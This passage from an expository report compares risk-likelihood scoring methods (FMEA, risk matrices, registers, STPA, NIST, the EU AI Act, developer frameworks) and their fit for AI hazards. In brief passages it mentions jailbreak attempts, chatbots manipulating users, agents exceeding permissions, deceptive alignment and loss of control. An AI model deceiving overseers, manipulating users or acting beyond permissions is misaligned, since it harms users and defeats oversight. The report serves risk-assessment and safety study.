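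According to an account of the research from the think tank NCPA, the country spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. At $5.4 million per year of life saved, that spending saved about half a year of life. Spent on heart transplants, at $158,000 per year of life, the same money would save almost 18 years. But this assumes that hospitals could perform more transplants at the same cost, and the supply of donor hearts is limited.

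The estimate of 60,000 lives depends on similar assumptions. Tengs and Graham had to assume that the published costs were accurate, that expanding a measure would not change its cost per life saved, and that money could move freely between regulators, companies and hospitals. They also counted only deaths, which undervalues toxin controls that prevent illness or protect wildlife. The figure is best read as an upper range for what a planner with complete control could achieve.

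The study by Tengs and her colleagues is also only weak evidence that missing numbers cause misallocation. They took their costs from existing analyses, so the spending was badly distributed even though somebody had already worked out the numbers for many of these measures.

### What carries over to AI

EPSS works because its developers collect evidence of attacks on about 12,000 different flaws a month, every flaw has its own identifier, and each forecast can be checked within 30 days. Some AI harms nearly meet these conditions. A chatbot company could give an identifier to each known method of tricking its model into breaking its rules, count how often users try each one, and forecast next month's attempts. It could do much the same with common errors, such as invented citations, by checking a sample of answers.

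Many other AI harms are rare, slow or hard to see. No one records a gradual loss of people's skills, or a shift in their political views, as an event with a date. Martinuz and Ceravolo had 11 events to test two rankings against and could not tell which was better, and there are no past AI catastrophes to test against. For these hazards, the EPA's rankings, which depend on judgement and values, are a closer model than EPSS.

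Gaps in detection could do more damage in AI than in computer security. Security companies know which flaws their sensors have no signature for. If an AI company can't detect when its chatbot manipulates a user, its records will show a frequency of zero, and copying that zero into a hazard list will make the list worse. An entry marked "nobody is measuring this" would be more useful than a false zero or a blank.

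Forecasts for research also have to extend much further ahead. A company can install a fix in days, so it needs a 30-day probability. A research project may take three years, by which time people will be using different AI models in different ways. A funder could start from a harm's current frequency to estimate its frequency in three years, but would also need to estimate how quickly the models, their users and the defences are changing.

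The EPA's difficulty in moving money may be less of a problem in AI safety. Private foundations and companies pay for much of the research, and statutes don't tie their budgets to particular hazards. They could act on a ranking within a year or two if they trusted it. But no single agency plans the field, so unless funders told each other what they were funding, they could all move money to the same few hazards at the top of the list and neglect those just below.

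## How risk registers and FMEA score likelihood, and how reliable the scores are

Few organisations have records like the ones behind EPSS, so an engineering team or government that wants likelihoods for its list of hazards usually asks people who know the system to pick scores from a scale. FMEA and risk registers both work this way, and their track record shows what might happen if the compilers of an AI hazard list asked experts to add likelihoods.

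### FMEA and the risk priority number

An organisation starts an FMEA by choosing a product or process, usually one in which mistakes are dangerous, and putting together a team from several professions. The team draws a flowchart, lists the possible failures at each step, and gives each one its three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. Multiplying the scores gives the *risk priority number*:

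RPN = S × O × D.

The team then recommends ways to prevent or limit the failures, starting with those that have the highest numbers.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft the summaries that patients take home, and its team gives two failures these invented scores.

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary gives ten times the right dose of a blood thinner | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
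| The summary repeats a paragraph | 2 | 8 | 10 | 160 |

The doctors who sign the summaries tend to miss a misplaced decimal point, and nobody looks for repeated paragraphs. The two failures have the same risk priority number (RPN), so they are ranked as equally urgent. But suppose the decimal error's occurrence score of 2 means one summary in 100,000, and the repeated paragraph's score of 8 means one in 20. A million summaries would then contain 10 potentially fatal doses and 50,000 repeated paragraphs, and any hospital would fix the doses first.

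### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

The scores rank failures but do not measure how far apart they are, so their product, the RPN, has no clear meaning, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. In their hospital study, an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant about once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 multiplies the frequency by about 6 but raises the RPN by 60%. Going from 8 to 9 multiplies the frequency by about 9 but raises the RPN by only 12.5%.

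Many different failures also end up with the same number. The three scores can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different values. Fifteen combinations give the 160 in the hospital example, and 24 give a product of 120. Most numbers up to 1,000 never occur. A product of whole numbers up to 10 cannot have a prime factor above 7, which rules out every multiple of 11, 13 and all larger primes. Other numbers, such as 960, have only small prime factors but would need a score above 10. The three highest possible values are therefore 1,000, 900 and 810.

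The same one-point change in a score can change the RPN by very different amounts, depending on the other two scores. A failure with scores of 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection has an RPN of 192, as does one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first RPN to 256 and the second to 216.

The car industry, which uses FMEA heavily, replaced the RPN with *action priorities* in 2019, in a joint handbook from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the VDA, Germany's car industry association. According to their slides on the change (AIAG and VDA, 2019), the RPN gives all three factors equal weight and cannot distinguish between the combinations that produce an RPN of 80. The new method uses a table that rates each of the 1,000 combinations as high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then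 detection, so the wrong dose would rank above the repeated paragraph.

A high rating means the team must find a suitable action or improve its controls, while a medium rating means it should (Bioprocess Online, *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*). Manufacturers did not rely on the RPN alone even before the change. Under the old method, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020).

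The table avoids arithmetic on ranks, but deciding which combinations deserve a high rating is partly a value judgement. The method also takes the occurrence scores as given, so a team that misjudges how often something happens can still get the wrong priority.

### How the scores compare with hospital records

*Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (Shebl et al., 2009) compared two FMEA teams from different teaching hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust. The teams separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They mapped the same main steps but mostly listed different failures and scored them differently, so the hospitals' priorities depended heavily on who was on each team.

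In their 2012 paper, Shebl and colleagues compared the failures the teams had listed with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 22 comparable incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had anticipated. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at another UK centre did about as well, anticipating 25 of 38 incidents.

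The antibiotic teams' occurrence scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year.

This mismatch is weaker evidence against the teams than it looks. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which voluntary reports captured only 1% of prescribing errors. At that rate, a monthly error would appear in the reports about once in eight years, so the teams may have been closer to the truth than the reports. The statistical test was also weak. The correlation between the teams' occurrence scores and the reporters' estimates was high (0.77) but not statistically significant, presumably because there were so few failures to compare. The missed doses are stronger evidence against the teams, because under-reporting cannot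 explain why the teams left out something that staff had reported.

Shebl and colleagues still think teams benefit from mapping a process and discussing what could go wrong, but they see no need to score the potential failures numerically. In effect, they recommend an unweighted list, which is reasonable for a hospital team that can fix much of what it finds in one process.

Even listing failure modes takes time that staff may not have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 analyses. They dropped 7 of the others because participants were too busy. Another way to improve the scores is to update them as incidents happen. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* tested a reporting system linked directly to a clinic's FMEA.

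Experts can disagree just as badly about AI. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's replies about mental health on several factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their ratings scored −0.001 for severity and −0.014 for likelihood. They disagreed most about the replies with the highest stakes. The disagreements were systematic, because the experts had different clinical approaches and different views of what AI should do. Averaging their ratings could therefore produce a score that none of them would defend. The study had only three experts, so it cannot show how common such disagreement is, but it gives a reason not to rely on one panel's scores.

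### The likelihood-impact matrix in the UK's risk register

Risk registers usually leave out detection and place each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact, called a *risk matrix*. The UK government's latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is a detailed example. It covers 95 risks, including pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks.

For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. It then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or two years for attacks and other malicious acts. For accidents and natural hazards, the estimate comes from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intentions and abilities and how vulnerable their targets are. Outside experts then challenge the results.

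Each likelihood or impact score corresponds to a fixed range. The impact examples here come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), which also has scores for effects on essential services, security, the environment and other areas.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
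| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The register avoids some of FMEA's problems. A likelihood score of 3 always means 1–5%, so an outsider can dispute it. Each step up in likelihood or deaths is about a fivefold increase, so a risk that is one step higher on likelihood and one step lower on deaths has roughly the same expected number of deaths. The government also rates its confidence in each score and shows the uncertainty as lines on the risk's individual chart.

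Each cell still covers a wide range. A risk that scores 3 for both likelihood and deaths could have anywhere from 0.4 expected deaths (1% × 41) to 10 (5% × 200). The scores can therefore rank risks in neighbouring cells in the wrong order. A 5.1% chance of killing 41 people scores higher than a 4.9% chance of killing 200, even though it has fewer expected deaths (2.1 compared with 9.8).

The different time periods also distort comparisons. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, yet both get the same score. The top category for deaths has no upper limit, so an event that killed 1,100 people would score the same as one that killed everybody. That hardly matters for most of the register's risks, but it would matter a lot for a list that included human extinction.

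Scores can also change sharply between editions. In the UK's National Risk Register, the impact score for failure of the water supply rose from 1, the lowest, in 2025 to 5 in 2026. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. Anyone who set priorities by the 2025 score would have badly underrated the risk.

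AI has no likelihood score of its own in this system. The UK government treats it as a *chronic* risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and considers how it affects sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks and argues that probability-based methods work less well for them because the risks are systemic and enduring. It uses scenarios and workshops instead. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes such scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

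The government's argument fits a slow loss of skills or jobs, but it fits a sudden loss of control less well. A sudden loss of control could require an emergency response, and the government does score risks of that kind, which it calls *acute*.

### When a matrix ranks worse than chance

A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order even when every score is correct. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Tony Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an older US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The weekly leak would get a higher severity rating because each spill is larger, so it would rank as a high risk and the frequent leak as a medium one. But the frequent leak spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the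 other.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that some matrices do worse than a coin toss. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the argument. Let likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and call anything below 0.5 low and anything above it high. A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, one that is high on both is a high risk, and the rest are medium. Suppose that the more severe hazards are less likely, so that

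likelihood = 0.75 − severity.

Three such hazards illustrate what goes wrong.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| In between | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

The hazard with the lowest rating has the largest risk. Along the whole line, every hazard rated low has a risk above 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below that. So whenever the matrix rates two of these hazards differently, it puts them in the wrong order, while ranking them at random would be right half the time.

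The matrix fails because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and hazards near the middle of this line are low on both scales. It fails in the same way whenever likelihood and severity add up to a fixed number between 0.5 and 1. If they add up to more than 1, hazards near the middle are high on both scales, and the matrix orders them correctly. A negative relationship between likelihood and severity therefore makes a matrix worse than chance only if the hazards also fall in certain parts of the grid.

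Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data, using Canadian estimates for 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but every risk the matrix rated medium was still larger than every risk it rated low. They found pairs in the wrong order only after adding made-up hazards that followed the same trend. Like the UK government, they used logarithmic scales, which suit quantities that vary by factors of thousands. But the low category was so broad that the largest risk in it was about 1,000 times the smallest.

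AI hazards probably have a similar pattern, with many common, mild errors and a few improbable catastrophes. A matrix with logarithmic scales could separate the extremes reasonably well, but it would be of little help in ranking hazards within a category.

Cox also worked out the conditions a sensible matrix must meet, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every hazard in the top category, red, should be a larger risk than every hazard in the bottom one, green. A small increase in likelihood and impact should not move a hazard straight from green to red. Hazards of equal risk should get the same colour, at least in the red and green categories. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. The cell with the highest likelihood and impact is red, all cells with the lowest likelihood or the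 lowest impact are green, and the rest are yellow.

Under this colouring, if the likelihood scale has three equal bands, the lowest goes up to 33%, so a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, like a 1% chance of a trivial one. A matrix meant to include catastrophic AI risks therefore needs much finer bands at the low end, as the UK register has, and an impact scale that does not stop at 1,000 deaths.

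### Proceeding without a likelihood

Some engineers avoid estimating the likelihood of software failures. Under IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), the international standard for medical device software, manufacturers set the probability of failure at 1 and classify the software by the harm a failure could cause after accounting for safeguards outside the software. Class A software cannot cause an unacceptable risk, class B could cause a non-serious injury, and class C could cause death or serious injury. Higher classes have stricter development requirements.

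The standard sets aside only the probability that the software fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. A manufacturer can still estimate the chance that a failure goes on to hurt someone. For example, if a pharmacist who checks every dose catches 95% of the wrong ones, 5% of wrong doses get past the check, and the manufacturer can measure this rate with test prescriptions.

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, replaces the probability of a software failure with the amount of control the software has. The categories run from software that acts on its own, with no chance for anything else to intervene, to software with no effect on safety. Engineers combine the category with the severity of a possible accident to get an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the software needs. Software that could cause a catastrophe on its own gets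 a 1, and engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and test it. Software that only gives information to a person who makes the decision gets a 3 at the same severity and needs less analysis.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further and rejects probabilities for software. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that software does what its design makes it do and does not wear out or break at random as a valve does. Most accidents involving software come from mistakes about what it should do. A failure rate for each part would miss these accidents because every part may be working as specified.

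Leveson also had evidence that invented probabilities can be dangerous. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In its safety analysis, the manufacturer had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving any justification.

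Leveson's alternative is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or *STPA*, which looks for failures of control instead of broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages, which the hospital's AI summaries can illustrate:

1. The analysts name the losses to avoid, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a patient going home with the wrong dose.
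2. They draw who or what controls each part of the process, and what feedback each controller gets. Here a doctor controls whether a summary goes out, and sees a draft on a screen.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe: if someone fails to take it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon. The doctor might approve a summary that contains the wrong dose.
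4. They work out why that could happen. Perhaps the screen shows the draft but not the original prescription, so the doctor has nothing to compare it with.

The result is a design requirement, such as showing the prescription beside the draft, and nobody has to estimate how often doctors miss errors. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists other strategies that don't depend on probabilities, such as building a system stronger than it needs to be, designing it to fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread.

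One reply to Leveson is that even predictable software receives unpredictable inputs. If one input in 10,000 triggers a design mistake, the software has a failure rate for that pattern of use. This reply is stronger for modern AI models, whose output is often partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat an AI system's reliability as a probability over repeated uses under stated conditions, but warn that the evidence for this probability may no longer hold once the model, its tools or its data change. Leveson's objection therefore remains strong for rare failures and for systems that change faster than anyone can test them.

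Another reply is that leaving out likelihood makes it harder to choose. If every software failure is given a probability of 1, failures differ only in their severity and the outside safeguards against them, and experience with security flaws showed that ranking by severity can waste a lot of effort. This matters less for a medical device, because the manufacturer has to make the whole device safe before selling it. A funder can support only some of the possible projects, and assuming that everything will fail does little to help it choose among them. Within a project, however, the assumption can be a good starting point. Researchers who work on AI control similarly assume that the AI system will try to do damage.

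### FMEA and STPA applied to AI

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by looking for failures at four levels. A component can fail, such as when a model invents a source. An AI agent can fail to follow its own checks, for example by retrying a task without limit. An agent can also act beyond its permissions. Finally, a group of agents, or the people overseeing them, can fail as a whole. For each failure, the team looks for causes, warning signs and controls.

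The highest level shows why likelihoods for separate parts can mislead. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss one error in 100. If their mistakes were independent, only one error in 10,000 would get past both. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so the true figure could be close to one in 100. They also use incident accounts that lack a measure of exposure only to identify causes, not to calculate failure rates.

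An FMEA entry for an AI catastrophe is much harder to score. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the component is the training meant to align a model with people's wishes, and the failure is *deceptive alignment*, where the model only appears to share those wishes. The cause is rewarding answers that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. They rate the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero", and conclude that the resulting score justifies significant investment in measuring and reducing the risk.

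That conclusion may be right, but the occurrence rating contributes almost nothing to it. "Low but non-zero" could mean one in 20 or one in a billion, and the high score comes from severity alone. The entry's account of the cause is more useful because it gives researchers something specific to study.

STPA suits such hazards better because it does not need a likelihood estimate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that an AI system might do exactly what it was trained to do and still create a hazard if the controls around it are inadequate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight system-level hazards and turns hazards into constraints. One constraint is that safeguards must always match or exceed a deployed model's actual abilities. Unlike a heading such as "loss of control", this constraint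 suggests a research problem, which is how to find out a model's abilities before its safeguards fall behind.

But STPA also produces a list without likelihoods. The list is much more specific than the MIT Repository, and each entry comes with a cause that someone could remove, yet analysts who find 200 ways to lose control of an AI system still have to decide which to address first.

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) breaks likelihood and impact into 64 factors that an organisation can check, so that scores rely less on guesswork. To judge how likely a system is to discriminate, for example, a team would look at whether anyone has tested it for bias, how varied the affected population is, and how often similar problems have occurred, instead of choosing a score directly. Two teams would probably agree more often about whether a test took place than about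 whether a risk is a 3 or a 4. But the method then adds up the factor scores, and a higher total does not necessarily mean a higher probability. Someone would have to compare past totals with later failures to find out how much each factor matters.

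## What AI risk frameworks and laws require on likelihood

Regulators and standards bodies could settle some of these disputes by fixing a scale for likelihood and a minimum amount of evidence for each score. So far they have mostly left both to the organisations that do the scoring. The main AI frameworks and laws include probability in their definitions of risk, and several call for estimating it. The largest AI developers choose which catastrophic hazards to test for mainly by how severe the harm would be and what a model can do, and seldom by how probable the harm is.

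### The NIST framework

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's first chapter, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

The chapter also explains why the probability is hard to estimate. Laboratory results may differ from results in real use, and a risk that looks small early in development may grow later. A developer often doesn't know how customers will use its model, and the customers may not know how the developer measured the model's risks. Experts don't agree on reliable metrics, and people can game or oversimplify existing ones. When an AI system takes over a human task, the organisation also needs to know how often people got that task wrong. NIST warns that a risk that can't be measured isn't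 necessarily high or low.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under subcategory MAP 5.1, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact. It can base these on expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data. Under MANAGE 1.2, it decides which risks to treat first according to their impact, their likelihood, and the resources or methods available. The resources and methods criterion is something like tractability, which hazard lists usually omit.

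An organisation that did both would have the weights that an unweighted list lacks, but their quality could vary widely. MAP 5.1 sets no scale, time period or minimum evidence, and almost anything could count as "other data". Under the Playbook, NIST's companion set of suggestions, each organisation chooses its own scale for impacts, from simple red, amber and green ratings to an econometric model. NIST does suggest that an organisation use the same scale for all its AI systems. But it describes the suggestions as voluntary, and organisations can also choose which of the framework's subcategories to apply.

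Suppose the staff of one hospital meet for an hour and rate the likelihood of a wrong dose in an AI-written summary as "amber". A second hospital checks 50,000 summaries against the prescriptions, finds 15 wrong doses, and records a frequency of 3 in 10,000. Both hospitals have done what MAP 5.1 describes, but nobody could show that the "amber" rating was wrong, and a third hospital could learn something only from the measured frequency.

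MEASURE 1.1 has organisations start by measuring the most significant risks, so they must judge significance before they have measurements. A team that wrongly thinks a hazard is improbable may never measure it, and so never discover the mistake. NIST partly guards against this by calling, in the same subcategory, for a record of the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure. This record would at least keep unmeasured hazards from being mistaken for improbable ones.

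In one passage of *Framing Risk*, NIST disregards likelihood. It says that development and deployment should stop if significant harm is imminent, if severe harm is already occurring, or if "catastrophic risks are present". The first two conditions describe harms that are certain or nearly so. Read literally, the third would stop a project over any chance of catastrophe, however small. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so in practice each developer decides when a catastrophic risk counts as present.

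### The Generative AI Profile and the revision under way

In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It names 12 risks, in alphabetical order:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or confidently stated false content
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
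- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that come from other companies' data or software

The Profile, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, repeats the framework's definition of risk. It notes that some risks are likely to materialise in a given context and that others may be unlikely or speculative, but it doesn't sort its 12 risks into these groups or give a probability for any of them. It says it covers only risks for which some empirical evidence existed at the time and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

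Like the "observed" label in the Weidinger group's taxonomies, that rule filters risks only crudely by likelihood. The Profile lists confabulation, which chatbots do every day, alongside help with a nuclear weapon, which would be extremely rare, and gives neither a weight. One of its more than 200 suggested actions is for organisations to rank harms from deepfakes and other misleading content by likelihood and impact. The Profile is therefore close to an unweighted list, and readers have to weight the risks themselves.

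This division of labour makes sense because the risks under the 12 headings have very different probabilities for a system that drafts hospital summaries and one that writes advertisements, so no single number per heading would suit both. But NIST could still publish reference figures, such as the range of confabulation rates on common tasks. It could also offer a standard likelihood scale with percentages attached, like the one in the UK government's National Risk Register.

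NIST may yet do so. It is revising the 2023 framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but by late 2026 it had replaced neither document. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would change which hazards the framework mentions but would not improve how organisations weigh them.

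In April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a planned profile for power grids and other critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* page (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. NIST's newest guidance on quantifying risk is a draft that covers technology in general, which NIST announced in October in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026). It would help organisations express technology risks, including those from "super intelligence", in financial and other terms, so that executives could compare them with ordinary business risks when allocating resources. The draft is open for comment until 7 December.

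### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk in two ways. ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product safety standards, defines it as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Touzet and colleagues prefer the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI, because ISO 31000 is mainly about risks to the organisation itself and AI can harm everyone else.

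Whether an assessment measures harm to the organization or to the people affected can change how it ranks risks. In a hypothetical case, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year because of their age, and the employer faces a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit costing $1 million. The employer's expected loss is $10,000 a year, so it might reasonably rank the tool below a leaking roof. An estimate of harm to the applicants would rank the tool much higher. An employer using ISO 31000 could also rank it that high, but only if it counts fair treatment of applicants among its objectives.

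ISO 31000 recommends that organisations consider the likelihood of events and their consequences, along with how confident they are in the analysis. Organisations can express likelihood in words or numbers and base it on data or judgement. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts this guidance to AI and also allows qualitative or quantitative scales for likelihood. Both standards are guidance, so they give organisations a process for estimating likelihood but don't require any particular level of accuracy.

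### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the product safety definition of risk in Article 3. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or grading exams, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers must also consider data collected after the system goes on sale.

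"Reasonably foreseeable" is a low bar for the provider's list of risks, since people can foresee many very improbable harms. The provider considers likelihood in the next step, when it estimates each risk, but Article 9 doesn't specify a method or scale. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. For example, a provider could set a maximum rate of wrong rejections, but the law doesn't specify whether that should be 1% or 10%.

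Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. This tractability limit makes sense for a law about what one company must do, but providers' risk files will therefore include little about harms that no single company can prevent, such as the combined effect of many hiring tools that all reject the same people.

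The missing details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which explain how to comply with the Act. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues report in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) that the full list of these standards had still not appeared after its deadline, and that amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026. In the meantime, they used ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 as strong candidates. Those standards would give providers a process to follow, but a provider that relied on ISO 31000's definition of risk could assess risks to its business rather than the harm to people that the Act is about.

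### The EU's Code of Practice

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act uses a different concept, *systemic risk*, which covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This amount is easy to count, but it is a weak indicator of how likely any particular harm is.

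A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 explains how developers of these models can meet their duties. Under the Code, developers must look for systemic risks and always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk they identify, they build scenarios, model how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity.

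On paper, the Code is the most demanding of these documents on likelihood. Developers must estimate a hazard's likelihood as well as name it, using model tests and other information they have gathered. But the Code accepts estimates in words as well as numbers, and one of its examples of an acceptable format pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. As with the "low but non-zero" rating for deceptive alignment, two developers could use "unlikely" for very different probabilities. If they put such words into a matrix, their rankings would also be subject to the errors that Cox described.

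Under the Code, developers must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, using tiers they define at least partly by a model's capabilities. They may add risk estimates to these tiers but don't have to. So a developer could estimate a probability, as the Code requires, and then not use it to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter system in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset risk limits. A common limit would force developers to express their estimates in comparable units. It would also require governments to decide how large a chance of catastrophe they will tolerate, which none of these documents does.

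### How developers choose which hazards to test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for choosing them. A risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means people could not have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with older tools.

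"Plausible" is the criterion closest to likelihood, but it requires only that someone can describe a causal chain from the model's ability to the harm, whether the probability is one in ten or one in a million. "Measurable" means that OpenAI must be able to test whether a model has the ability, but it doesn't have to estimate how often anyone would use it to do damage.

The framework sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a person directing each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI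 was rewriting the framework, so the criteria may change.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models with certain abilities, such as being able to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In May 2025 the company applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, added regular reports that assess overall risk by considering capabilities, threats and safeguards together. For its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets "critical capability levels" at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it.

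Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, and that a capability score is something to put into a risk model, not the result that comes out of it. For misuse, a simple version of such a model is

extra harm per year = a × (s₁ − s₀) × h,

where a is the number of attempts a year, s₁ and s₀ are the chances that an attempt succeeds with and without the AI model, and h is the harm from each success. A capability test helps to estimate s₁. Suppose a model raises the chance of a successful attack on a hospital's computers from 1% to 3%. If criminals make 50 attempts a year, the model adds one successful attack. If they make 5,000, it adds 100, although the capability score is the same. The model may also increase the number of attempts by making attacks easier, and a capability test would not reveal that.

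Thresholds still work well as a first screen. If a model gives attackers no help, s₁ − s₀ is about zero and the developer doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. Developers can test for this before release, when there is no record of misuse. Thresholds become less useful once models cross them, as Astra has. OpenAI then has to decide how much to spend on each safeguard, which depends on who would misuse the model, how often, and how well the safeguards would stop them.

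The Code of Practice calls for probabilities, which may push developers further towards estimating them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company meets the Code. OpenAI is also keeping its Preparedness Framework, which selects risks without using probabilities, as its own approach to the most serious risks.

### Is low coverage a fault?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's framework with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Saeri helped build. They classified how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI to act, from "allows" (weakest) to "demands" (strongest).

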